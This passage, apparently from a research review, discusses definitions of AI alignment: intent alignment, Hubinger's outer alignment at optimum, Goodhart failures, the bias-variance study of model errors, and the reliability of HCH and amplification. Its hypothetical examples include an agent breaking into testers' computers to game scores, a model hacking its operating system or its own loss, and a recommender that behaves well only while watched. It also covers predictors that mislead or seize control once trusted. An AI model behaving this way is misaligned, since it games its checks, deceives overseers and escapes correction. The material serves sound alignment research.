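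Shah replied that the system, as Kosoy described it, was not intent aligned, though he granted that the case was fuzzy. He found it especially clear that the system was not corrigible. He thought someone with all the information could usually say fairly clearly whether a system was intent aligned. He also thought corrigibility had a better informal definition, though it too would leave ambiguous cases.

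Kosoy also objected that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm, not just on the algorithm itself. The same program could be described as "trying to do what H wants, with bad assumptions" or "trying to maximise a certain function of H's behaviour". Shah agreed that this involves an interpretation, though not necessarily a human's. He still thought the interpretation could provide a lot of evidence about whether a system is safe.

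### An AI that thinks it is in a simulation

Kosoy's other example involves a well-meaning AI called Alpha and a malicious superintelligence called Beta. Suppose Beta can simulate Alpha's situation, and Alpha comes to believe that it is probably in one of these simulations. Beta can design the simulated world so that the user there wants Alpha to take a certain irreversible action. If Alpha is actually in the real world, it takes the action there, which is disastrous for its real user and benefits Beta. Alpha is trying to help throughout, but it is wrong about where it is.

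Shah accepted that this was possible in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially if developers specifically trained Alpha to be corrigible. If Alpha could predict that the user would reject the action, taking it would show that Alpha was not corrigible, and it would be hard to call Alpha intent aligned.

Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict the opposite, because the user in the simulated world would approve. Asking the real user might not help either, if someone has manipulated the user into agreeing and Alpha's belief that it is in a simulation has disabled its defences against manipulation. She also thought Shah was conceding, by appealing to corrigibility, that intent alignment is not enough on its own.

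They disagreed about how much such a case should matter. Shah had seen no argument that it was likely. He thought the first advanced AIs might not think about simulations, and it might be impossible to construct a sufficiently convincing simulation. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the loss would be great and the solution would take a long time to find.

Shah defended working on intent alignment even if it left some cases out, using an example in which someone has to say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 percent chance of misreporting each toss. Another reports every toss perfectly, but there is only a 50 percent chance of building it in time. Using the imperfect machine would give the right answer about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for trying to build the perfect one, counting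 lucky guesses when it is not ready. Shah was arguing that an incomplete solution to a large part of the problem can be better than a complete one that may never arrive, though he did not mean the numbers to describe AI.

### Assumptions that do all the work

Kosoy wanted to replace intent alignment with a mathematical guarantee called a subjective regret bound. Regret is the difference between the value a system achieves and the best value it could have achieved. The bound limits regret relative to the system's prior, the probabilities it assigns to different possibilities before it learns anything. She expected a suitable prior to guarantee that some actions, such as doing nothing or asking the user carefully limited questions, are safe in the short term. Beta could then never persuade Alpha to act without consulting the user.

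Shah pointed out that the same prior would also protect an intent-aligned Alpha. Kosoy agreed, but argued that the protection would then come entirely from the assumptions about the prior. To show why, she imagined a system whose prior includes a symbol called "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the system maximises expected true reward, it counts as intent aligned, and any harm it does is an "innocent" mistake. But she wrote that "such an agent can be anything at all" unless its designers add specific assumptions about what the true reward is.

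This is a serious problem for the narrow definition, because a designer can satisfy the *de dicto* reading with just a label, while the system's beliefs about what the label refers to determine everything it does.

Shah asked whether Kosoy's bounds depended just as much on their assumptions. Kosoy replied that a bound is useful because it shows whether a given set of assumptions is sufficient. Researchers need knowledge from fields such as physics, cognitive science and experimental machine learning to find out whether the assumptions are realistic.

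Their attempt to apply the definition to an actual proposal settled little. Kosoy listed 14 features of a scheme she had designed and said she could not tell which were necessary for intent alignment. Shah thought an intent-aligned AI should have several of them, called others mere implementations, and was not sure what three were about. Kosoy answered that she did not understand his reply.

### Where a mistake becomes another goal

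The assistant who buys apples and the system that buys crisps are both wrong about what H wants. Christiano considers the assistant aligned, but Shah does not consider a system like the crisp buyer aligned, so being wrong about what H wants cannot be what distinguishes the two cases.

The two systems differ in how they respond to H. If H mentions oranges, the assistant puts the apples back, but the other system interprets whatever H does about the crisps as further evidence of wanting crisps. This suggests a rule that fits both verdicts. A system is wrong about what the user wants as long as the user has some practical way to correct it. If nothing the user can say or do would change its course, it is optimising something else, whatever its designers called the goal.

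The rule makes the distinction a matter of degree, since H might persuade one system with a word and another only after months of argument. The distinction also depends on who is available to help, because an engineer could rewrite the crisp buyer's assumptions even though H cannot. The rule also handles the simulation case badly, because Alpha might respond to correction until it takes the irreversible action, when correction is too late.

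The Google DeepMind report's test would probably classify the crisp buyer as misaligned too, because the false assumption is inside the system. Kosoy's question doesn't arise under that test, because the result doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do.

### Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also look at how existing models fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing goals nobody intended, or by acting in nonsensical ways that further no goal. They compared the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

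Their method is to run the same model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct result, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

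In their coding tasks, for example, a model writes a program and automatic tests check whether it works. Suppose its programs pass a certain test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). The variance's share of the error is therefore p. If the model passes the test in 90 percent of its attempts, 90 percent of its error on that test counts as variance, and if it always fails, none of its error does.

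For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, and two alternative formulas produced similar results. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about an AI's own attitudes to risks from advanced AI. All the models date from 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

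On every task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but substantially more incoherent.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned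 to move toward it steadily.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. If squared bias and variance start out equal, averaging ten answers lowers variance's share of their sum from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Averaging is much harder with actions, because an AI often cannot undo what it did and try again.

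Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, benign failures may make up a larger share of failures than many misalignment researchers have assumed. That would not show that benign failures are more dangerous than malign ones, because the paper measures the share of error that is inconsistent, regardless of how much harm the errors do, and this share can rise while the total number of errors falls.

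### What consistency shows about trying

Consistent errors need not be malign. If the program that recommends drugs always misreads the same kind of chart, its error is all bias and no variance, but it is still benign. In the coding tasks, a model that never passes a test because it does not understand the problem also scores zero for incoherence, just as it would if it sabotaged the code every time.

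Inconsistent errors need not be benign either. Suppose a software agent breaks into the testers' computer in one of every ten attempts at a test, to find out how they score the results. If staying out counts as correct, the arithmetic from the coding tasks applies, and 90 percent of the agent's error counts as variance. Yet every break-in may follow a careful plan with many steps and overcome several obstacles.

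Even someone who could watch each attempt would find the agent hard to classify, because it might do exactly the same things for different reasons. If it wants a high score and does not care whether the testers object, it is competently pursuing an unintended goal. If it has concluded that the testers want it to look for weaknesses in their computers, it is mistaken about what they want.

Hägele and colleagues also recognise that bias can come from an inner failure or from an outer one, in which the training objective is wrong. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were not meaningfully wrong. Where objectives are badly specified, they worry that this source of bias would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable. The council's complaints system, for example, would disconnect the line every time, and a better search would only make it do so more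 reliably. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results make research on misspecified goals more important.

The researchers could measure bias only where they had a correct answer to compare with. For open-ended questions about AI risk, they measured how much the models' replies varied in meaning. When asked about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. This is evidence that the model has no fixed answer to that question. It is weaker evidence about the model's aims, since a person with one firm aim may also answer differently each time.

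Another possible test is to correct the system and see whether the error returns. People often judge each other this way. A mistake that stops once someone points it out was probably honest, while one that keeps returning in new forms, always to the same person's benefit, probably was not. With AI systems, this test can mislead in both directions. A program that cannot read a certain chart may keep misreading it after many corrections. A program that is trying to increase a manufacturer's sales may accept every correction while its developers are watching, then return to its old recommendations afterwards.

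Looking inside the model, as Christiano proposed, gives more direct evidence of what it is trying to do. Developers might find that the drug program tracks each product's manufacturer. They would still have to show that this information influences its recommendations, because many honest doctors know who makes the drugs they prescribe.

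## Why the formal definition says "trying"

Hubinger's claim that imitative amplification has an aligned optimum depends on a definition he gave in January 2020. He and his co-authors had earlier described outer alignment as matching the loss function to the intended goal, but he now found this too vague. If the goal is to maximise some quantity U, the loss L = b − aU, with a positive and b any number, would match it exactly, because L falls whenever U rises. Hubinger thought it would be nearly impossible to find such a loss for the goals people care about.

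It was also unclear whether a loss function can be aligned by itself, since a trained model's safety also depends on its architecture and training procedure. Hubinger studied the loss separately because he thought loss functions tend to outlast the other parts. For example, researchers have become steadily better at training models to classify images, but they soon replaced the simple networks they first used. An aligned loss function might likewise stay useful as models change.

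### The definition step by step

Hubinger called the property he was looking for "outer aligned at optimum", and defined it in three steps:

1. A model M is a function from inputs to outputs, M: X → Y. For the town council's adviser, X is the set of possible questions and Y the set of possible answers.
2. The lowest loss that any model achieves is ℓ\* = min L(M).
3. L is outer aligned at optimum if every model M\* with L(M\*) = ℓ\* is trying to do what we want.

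The word "every" makes the test strict. If two models tie for the lowest loss, minimizing the loss does not favor either one, so L fails if even one optimal model has bad aims.

The result also depends on which models are in the comparison. When a commenter raised this, Hubinger agreed and said he had used the class of all functions, which is obviously too large but makes the definition fully general. A real network can represent only some functions. If none of them matches HCH exactly, the one with the lowest loss will only approximate HCH, and the definition doesn't guarantee anything about what that approximation is trying to do.

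A loss with no lowest value passes the test automatically. Suppose the loss of the program that recommends drugs falls by one for every extra packet sold, without limit. For any model there is another that sells more, so there is no optimal model that could fail the test.

### Why an unreachable optimum might matter

Although training stops short of the optimum, Hubinger cared about it because of Goodhart's law. A loss that works well with current models may stop being a good guide as more capable models push it lower. Researchers distinguish four ways this can happen, and a council that judges its buses by the number of complaints could run into all of them:

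- Regressional Goodhart: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so the best scores are partly luck. The route with the fewest complaints probably has good service, but it may also have had an unusually quiet month.
- Extremal Goodhart: the measure follows the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. A route with no complaints at all may have no passengers.
- Causal Goodhart: the measure and the goal usually move together, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Disconnecting the complaints line does not make the buses run on time.
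- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with different aims learns how the measure works and exploits it. A bus company might pay unhappy passengers to keep quiet.

Hubinger argued that alignment at the optimum almost entirely rules out causal and extremal failures, because the connection between low loss and alignment still holds at the extreme. It rules out regressional and adversarial failures only in the limit. Before training reaches that limit, a model might pursue a stand-in for the intended goal or behave well only to deceive its developers. He classed the first as a regressional failure and the second as an adversarial one.

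This assurance is limited because it covers only the optimum. A loss could produce harmless models today and at the optimum but dangerous ones in between. Hubinger acknowledged that the property does not guarantee alignment, though he thought it would make Goodhart failures much less likely.

In a later debate about AI risk, a commenter objected more generally to reasoning from perfect optimisation, arguing that nobody will train anything close to it. The commenter compared such reasoning to opposing bigger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole. The commenter was criticising an argument for pessimism, but the objection applies equally to optimism based on the optimum being aligned.

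### Two meanings of "optimal"

A commenter on Hubinger's post asked why the definition needs the word "trying", since the literal optimal model surely does what we want and never has even benign failures. Hubinger replied that he was happy with an optimal model that is just trying to do what we want. He wanted to argue that HCH is aligned even though it still has benign failures. He added that his post "only makes sense if you adopt a definition of alignment that excludes benign failures".

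It seems odd that the best possible model should make mistakes, but the model with the lowest loss need not be the one that best serves people's wishes. As an illustration, suppose HCH answers 97 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the loss is the share of questions on which a model disagrees with HCH. Three possible models would then score as follows:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that match HCH | Loss |
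|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of HCH | 97 | 100 | 0% |
| Copy of HCH that sabotages one correct answer | 96 | 99 | 1% |
| Model that is always right | 100 | 97 | 3% |

The exact copy repeats all three of HCH's errors and has the lowest possible loss. The model that is always right has a loss of 3 percent, and training would push it to give wrong answers to those three questions. Even the saboteur has a lower loss than the model that is always right, because the loss measures how often a model disagrees with HCH, not how much harm the disagreements do.

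The example simplifies the scheme, which compares a model with a human who consults that same model, not with a fixed set of HCH's answers. A model that is always right would give her better help, so she might avoid some of HCH's errors. But she would still make some errors if HCH makes any, assuming that chains of sub-questions end, each question has one correct answer, and she always responds to the same information in the same way.

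To see why, suppose HCH gets a question wrong. If it also got one of the sub-questions wrong, we can move down to that sub-question and repeat. Because the chain ends, we eventually reach a question that the human answered wrongly even though every reply she received was correct, or without asking anything. A model that is always right would give her the same correct replies, so she would make the same mistake. The model would then disagree with her, so its loss on that question would be above zero.

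The commenter's assumption holds for some tasks. Lukas's post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* separates tasks where a program can verify success, such as winning at chess, from tasks where people supply the correct answers. In chess, the model with the lowest loss plays as well as possible. When people supply the answers, Lukas defines optimal performance by what the person would have answered. In imitative amplification, that person is the overseer, so her answer counts as correct under the loss even when she is wrong.

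The choice of loss also affects which of the overseer's mistakes the optimal model repeats. Suppose she answers a yes-or-no question correctly 97 percent of the time and her errors are random. If the loss counts disagreements, the best model always gives the right answer and disagrees with her 3 percent of the time. A model that erred at random as often as she does would disagree with her 5.8 percent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). But developers usually train language models with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and the best model then gives the wrong answer a probability of 3 percent. If the overseer makes the same mistake every time, the optimal model repeats it under either loss.

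### Two tests for the same optimum

The commenter expected every model with the lowest possible loss to do what we want, but Hubinger requires only that every such model be trying to do what we want.

He wrote that optimal models should be "at least trying", which suggests that D lies inside T. The definition treats a model as a function, which includes its response to every possible input. For a well-guarded hostile system, that includes inputs showing that the guards have left. A function that does what people want on every input never acts on any hostility, so a system that behaves well only because it is guarded is not a counterexample.

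HCH is outside D because of its three errors. It is in T if it is trying to help, but the good intentions of each person in the tree don't guarantee that it is.

The stricter test has the advantage of showing developers whether they could rely on the optimum's answers. But almost any loss based on human answers would fail it, because people make mistakes. A loss that rewards a manufacturer's sales would fail too, so the test wouldn't help a developer choose between the two. Hubinger's test can separate them, but it cannot separate a well-meaning HCH that gets 97 questions right from one that gets 60 right. It also doesn't distinguish errors about bus timetables from errors about the controls of a nuclear reactor.

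### Different computations with the same outputs

A commenter called Ofer argued that almost no loss function can pass Hubinger's test. For any optimal model M, we can imagine a model M′ that is identical except that it first hacks the computer's operating system or commits "mind crimes" (harming conscious beings simulated inside a computation). Formally, M′ gives the same output as M for every input, so its loss is just as low. But M′ is not aligned, so the loss function fails the test. Ofer later added that a loss function might escape this argument if it depends on something besides the model's output.

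The objection exposes a mismatch in the definition, which represents a model only as a function but also describes what the model is trying to do. If two programs can compute the same function with different intentions, the function alone does not determine what either is trying to do.

When someone asked whether the loss covers only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, Hubinger said he would include every possible channel in the function. A signal that hacks the operating system would then be an output, and M and M′ would be different functions. This helps only if the loss measures those extra outputs. If it compares only the text of the answers, M′ still has the lowest possible loss. In imitative amplification, the loss would have to compare everything the model does to the computer with what the overseer would do to it. Mind crimes would remain a problem, because they can happen entirely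 within the computation and produce no output.

Dai asked about the related case of a model that exploits a security hole to change its own loss. Hubinger would call this an outer alignment failure, because he counts the ways a loss can be hacked as part of the loss function's specification. In his view, the objective and its environment belong to outer alignment, and the architecture and optimisation procedure belong to inner alignment.

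Lukas preferred to leave unofficial channels out of outer alignment. If they count, any model with a powerful enough side channel makes its loss outer misaligned, even if nothing in training encourages the model to use that channel. He suspected that ordinary supervised training does not encourage any particular use of side channels, and thought developers could deal with them separately. This meets Ofer's objection by narrowing the claim. An outer aligned loss would then be one whose optimum gives aligned official answers, and developers would still have to check what the program does to the computer.

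### What a predictor is trying to do

Dai also asked whether the definition applies to predictors in general. HCH consists of people, and it makes sense to ask what people are trying to do. But Dai did not know what "trying to do what we want" could mean for other predictors, such as a model that forecasts rainfall. Hubinger replied that he was not exactly sure what Dai was asking.

The question matters for imitative amplification because imitation is a form of prediction. As Lukas points out, a model that imitates a person predicts what the person would do and then does it. Any general reason to think predictors are misaligned at their optimum would therefore also apply to imitators.

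Hubinger had given such a reason in his May 2020 review of safety proposals. He thought optimal prediction would involve Bayesian inference from a universal prior, which weighs every computer program that might have produced the data. Christiano had argued that such a prior could be malign, because some of the programs might contain intelligent agents that predict accurately for a while to gain influence, then give misleading predictions once people rely on them. Hubinger therefore judged two proposals that depend on prediction to be probably outer misaligned, while he judged imitative amplification to be probably outer aligned.

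Lukas thought this was inconsistent, and that the argument about the prior failed in both cases. He defined optimal performance as giving the best answer to every input the model ever receives, so a model that sacrifices accuracy to gain power is not optimal. If a model answers every science question correctly, changing an answer to gain influence would make that answer wrong. He therefore treated malign predictors as an inner alignment problem. Developers may fail to notice that a model with a perfect record in training is not optimal and will mislead them later.

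This makes Dai's question unimportant for some predictors. If only one answer to each question has the lowest loss, an optimal model must give that answer whatever it is trying to do. An optimal imitator of the overseer must therefore give her answers, which reflect her aims as well as her mistakes.

Predictions that influence events are harder to deal with. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, they could all have the lowest possible loss. The definition covers every optimal model, so someone would have to check all of them. Lukas also worried that a predictor might achieve the lowest loss by making the world easier to predict, which it could do by killing everyone.

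The result can also depend on whether the loss counts each answer separately. Lukas considered a test of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in which some string of words would drive the researchers mad and make them hand over control of the world. If "optimal" means the lowest total loss over all of history, the best strategy may be to output that string, take control and arrange to receive easy questions. But the string counts as a wrong answer if "optimal" means predicting every word correctly.

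Lukas preferred to count each answer separately because he thought this matched what supervised training encourages. He predicted that a model would still learn to avoid a wrong answer that brought a small penalty followed by ten easy questions. His critic tentatively agreed for the simplest training method, but thought the effect could be the opposite if developers also run a second procedure that adjusts the training settings. The critic also suspected that such models look safe only because their loss ignores later consequences, and doubted that the approach would work more generally.

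Even Lukas was not sure that "aligned" is the right word for every predictor. He would call a bad image classifier aligned but less useful than a good one, though he had some sympathy for the view that it makes no sense to talk about a classifier's alignment.

### Replacing "trying" with a policy that makes no mistakes

Ten months after his first definition, Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, gave an account of intent alignment that does not use the word "trying". It relies on the idea of a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The main terms are:

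- Impact alignment: the agent does not take actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- Behavioural objective: the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Formally, it is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour.
- Intent alignment: the optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned.
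- Outer alignment: every model that performs optimally on the training objective, with perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- Capability robustness: the agent performs well on its behavioural objective, even in situations unlike those in training.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* explains in a footnote that the optimal policy represents how the agent would behave if it never made "mistakes". Benign failures therefore don't count against an agent's intent alignment, because the definition applies to its behaviour without mistakes.

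Hubinger reached this wording after a commenter asked what it means for an objective to be aligned. The commenter described a robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot may pursue it just by looking for good moves, while a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Is the objective aligned if the robot is too weak to do harm? Hubinger first revised the definition so that intent alignment depended on outer alignment, but outer alignment already depended on intent alignment. After the commenter pointed out that this was circular, Hubinger rewrote the definition in terms of optimal policies. Under the final wording, even the weak robot fails the definition if the best way to win involves drugging someone.

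For imitative amplification, these definitions involve two different optima. In the example with 100 questions, perfect training produces HCH, which gets 97 right. Judging whether HCH is intent aligned means working out what it appears to be aiming at and imagining a policy that pursues this aim perfectly. If HCH is aiming to answer correctly, the imagined policy gets all 100 right. HCH is intent aligned if those answers lead to no harmful actions, but it is not impact aligned if any of its own three errors is harmful.

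This reasoning works only if the three errors count as errors. HCH's behaviour fits the aim of answering correctly on 97 of the questions. It also fits the aim of giving exactly the answers that HCH gives, and it fits that aim on all 100. The optimal policy for that second aim is HCH itself, errors included, so HCH would not be intent aligned if any error is harmful. Choosing the first aim requires assuming that people sometimes fail to do what they are trying to do. The system that kept buying crisps went wrong because it assumed that people never fail in this way.

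A reviewer of the post similarly complained that it is far from clear what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" means. Until someone specifies how to infer a goal from imperfect behaviour, much of the original difficulty with "trying" remains in the new definition.

The behavioural definition does make one of the earlier problems easier. Another commenter pointed out that a model could achieve the lowest loss on any finite set of questions by memorising the answers, and that such a model does not seem intent aligned. If such a model is never intent aligned, no loss function could be outer aligned. Hubinger's requirement covers every input the model ever receives, including after training, but a large enough table of answers could still meet it. Under the behavioural definition, a table that responds exactly as HCH does has the same behavioural objective as HCH, so either both are intent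 aligned or neither is, and nobody has to decide whether a table can try to do anything.

Hubinger also claimed that intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter questioned whether failures of capability and failures of objective are separate enough to support this claim. The reviewer expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of failure.

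The reviewer who asked about inverse reinforcement learning tested Hubinger's claim on an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a powerful unaligned AI. The researcher means well, so if the result is a catastrophe, the claim implies that the researcher was not capability robust. The reviewer could not say in what sense this was true, because the definition requires only that an agent perform "well", without specifying how well. An HCH that gets 97 of 100 questions right performs well by most standards, but if one of the other three answers causes a catastrophe, Hubinger's implication holds only if "well" means avoiding that mistake.

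## Which failures HCH has, and whether good intent survives composition

Excluding benign failures helps imitative amplification only if HCH's failures are benign. Hubinger argued that HCH is "just a bunch of humans after all" and that there is a strong case that people who follow careful instructions are aligned. He also called the question complicated and asked readers who strongly disagreed to take his answer as given for now.

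Several researchers did not assume that good intent survives composition. A tree of well-meaning people can give a bad answer because someone makes a mistake or lacks a fact. It can also fail because a persuasive argument leads someone to commit sabotage, because the people are carrying out a program that none of them understands, or because of how messages spread among them.

### Slips, ignorance and bad divisions

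The simplest failures are clearly benign. Someone in the council's tree might write 1,300 passengers instead of 13,000, or might never have heard of the new school. These errors don't push the answer in any particular direction, and the person would correct them if anyone pointed them out.

A person may also divide a question badly, so that correct answers to the parts do not combine into a correct answer to the whole. The overseer might ask about each bus route separately and forget to ask whether passengers can change between them. Some tasks may have no good division. Dai cites translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence but not explain the steps to anyone else.

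In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that his method would lose abilities of this kind. If nobody in the tree sees the whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the task is divided finely enough, the tree may lose all its French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. This makes the tree less useful but doesn't give it a new goal.

Benign failures can still be terrible. Dai asked Christiano about an AI that commits mind crimes against simulated beings because it failed to learn that its user objects to them. Christiano called this a moral error and did not count it as a violation of alignment. He contrasted it with an AI that plots to kill everyone and hides its plan because it knows the user would object. By the same reasoning, if nobody in HCH realises that simulated beings can suffer, the failure is benign however many of them suffer. Dai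 thought that some errors about values must be too severe to excuse this way, but he did not know where to draw the line.

### How often a large tree goes wrong

Even if each person rarely makes an error, a large tree is likely to contain one. Suppose each person asks three sub-questions and the tree has five levels below the root, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 members. If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of making an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 97 percent.

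Now suppose three people answer each question and the majority decides. A vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three err, which has probability 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.0003. The chance that any of the 364 votes goes wrong falls to about 10 percent. This takes 1,092 people instead of 364, assuming that the three voters on each question share the same replies from below.

An error in the tree doesn't always spoil the final answer, because people can check the replies they receive. Let q be the chance that a wrong reply gets past the person who reads it. There are 3ᵈ people d steps below the root, and an error made there reaches the root with probability qᵈ. The expected number of errors that reach the root is 0.01, each person's chance of error, times the sum of (3q)ᵈ over all levels. If readers catch half of the errors, the expected number is 0.21 for a tree with five levels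 below the root and 1.7 for a tree with ten. If they catch three quarters, it stays below 0.04 however deep the tree is. With three sub-questions per person, readers therefore have to catch more than two thirds of the errors for a very deep tree to stay reliable.

Voting fails when the voters tend to make the same mistakes. If 1 percent of the questions contain an ambiguity that misleads everyone, all three voters give the same wrong answer, and the chance of an error somewhere in the tree is back at 97 percent. Voting can even make errors more likely. When a question misleads 60 percent of people, a majority of three gets it wrong 65 percent of the time.

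Checking fails when an error is contagious. If everyone who reads a certain message believes it and passes it on, q is 1, and one occurrence anywhere in the tree reaches the root. Extra voters don't help, because they read the same message.

### Persuasive and hostile inputs

Christiano worries that messages could turn people into saboteurs, not just mislead them. He imagines many copies of himself working together. On one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to "watch the world burn", and the others could outvote him. But a clever argument might convince a copy that he ought to sabotage the work, and ten copies shown the same argument would all be convinced. Christiano calls a sequence of messages with this effect an attack.

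*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) lists some forms an attack might take, including a misleading philosophical argument and blackmail. The attack may be in the original question, or someone may come across it while working. That person can include it in their reply, and whoever reads the reply can pass the attack to others in new sub-questions. The more people the tree has, the more likely it is that someone encounters an attack.

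It is hard to say whether this failure is benign. Christiano counts systems that end up serving an outside attacker among benign failures. A person who gives bad advice because of a forged timetable fits that description and is still trying to help, but the saboteur doesn't fit it, because he has stopped trying to help and uses his full ability against his colleagues. Hubinger's definition covers every possible input, so a single input that makes the tree act against its user seems to count against HCH, however rare.

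Careful instructions, such as to report strange arguments and not forward them, offer some protection here. But they cannot describe an attack nobody has thought of, and someone persuaded by such an argument may also decide that the instructions were a mistake.

### Christiano's induction

In March 2017, Christiano explained why good intent might survive many rounds of amplification. His argument is an induction in which the first case is benign and each step preserves that property. An agent is benign if it optimises in accordance with our preferences.

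1. The human overseer is benign.
2. If an overseer is benign, and training is robust enough, the model she trains is benign.
3. If a model is benign, a human working with many copies of it is benign.
4. The human in step 3 becomes the overseer in step 2, so every later model is benign as well.

Distillation is perfect in HCH, so step 2 holds automatically and the argument depends on steps 1 and 3. Christiano had not formalised the argument and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign agents as capable as the best of their kind.

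He warned that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the probability of error may grow exponentially from round to round. If the human consults ten copies of the model and one bad copy is enough to spoil the result, the failure rate grows about tenfold each round. A rate of one in a million becomes one in ten after five rounds, and after six rounds failure is more likely than not.

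### Reliability amplification

Christiano would handle random failures by combining several agents that usually work into a group that fails less often. He would pick three agents, let them talk, and have each propose an action. Each agent then approves any number of the proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent is bad with a small probability ε, two of the three are bad with probability roughly 3ε². When only one is bad, the result depends on whether the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good.

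Suppose they always can, and each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten. One round of voting and amplification then turns ε into about 30ε², which is lower only if ε is below 1/30, or 3.3 percent. A failure rate of 1 percent falls to 0.3 percent after one round and 0.03 percent after two, but a rate that starts at 5 percent rises.

Many real decisions have several good answers, and voting does not help a group that cannot agree on one. Christiano imagines agents that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If those with good answers have no way to agree, the group will still pick the bad one 1 percent of the time. In a long project, the three agents may have three different plans. If they vote for one agent's first step, they commit to a plan that the others may be unable to finish. They would have to work out a plan that all of them could carry on.

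The voters also need similar abilities. A bad agent much cleverer than the other two can use its vote to tip the choice between their proposals toward one with a flaw they cannot see. Criticising proposals also takes time away from the question, so each round of voting reduces capability somewhat. The scheme works only if amplification adds more capability than voting removes, for the same change in reliability. Christiano found this plausible but not certain, and wrote that without good reliability amplification, cascading failures "could well be a fatal problem".

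A commenter asked where the random failures would come from, since people usually fail because of something they encounter. If a question makes most people fail, voting makes matters worse. Christiano proposes a separate procedure for failures of that kind.

### Security amplification

Security amplification aims to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano hopes that very simple questions cannot contain an attack. Let k⁰ be the complexity of questions that people cannot usefully divide further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group can split a dangerous question into parts that are each too simple to corrupt whoever reads them.

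Christiano measures a question's complexity by how long it would take to find it by chance. His definition uses a process that picks questions at random, half the time from ordinary sources and half the time from the questions that would come up in answering another random question. If the process produces question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that turns up once in 10³⁰ draws, about 100. He was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

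By this measure, a sub-question is simpler than the question it came from if many other questions could have led to it. A question about buses might lead to "How many pupils will attend the new school?", but so might one about school meals or house prices. If every question splits into 16 parts, the sub-question is simpler as long as the bus question accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that lead to it. This means the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from.

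Developers could test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing one question every 30 seconds during working hours, would produce about two million a year. He expected a deliberate search to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack on a careful overseer and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin.

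Christiano had in mind a working procedure called meta-execution, in which nobody reads the whole input. People work with references to parts of it. For example, one person might consider "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" while other people hold the contents of the brackets. Christiano's example of a failure is a person who fails badly whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If different people look up the separate words and pass on only what the sentence means, perhaps nobody has to read the phrase.

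An argument that is more convincing than it should be is harder to defuse. A person could judge it in the abstract form with brackets, where its rhetoric has less effect. But an attacker might construct an argument that still convinces people when they examine why it convinced them, and when they examine that examination. Further division would not help against it. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and was unsure whether to call such an argument unreasonable.

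He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. Several years later, a reader searched for the two terms on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers publish, and found only one passing reference from the previous three years.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

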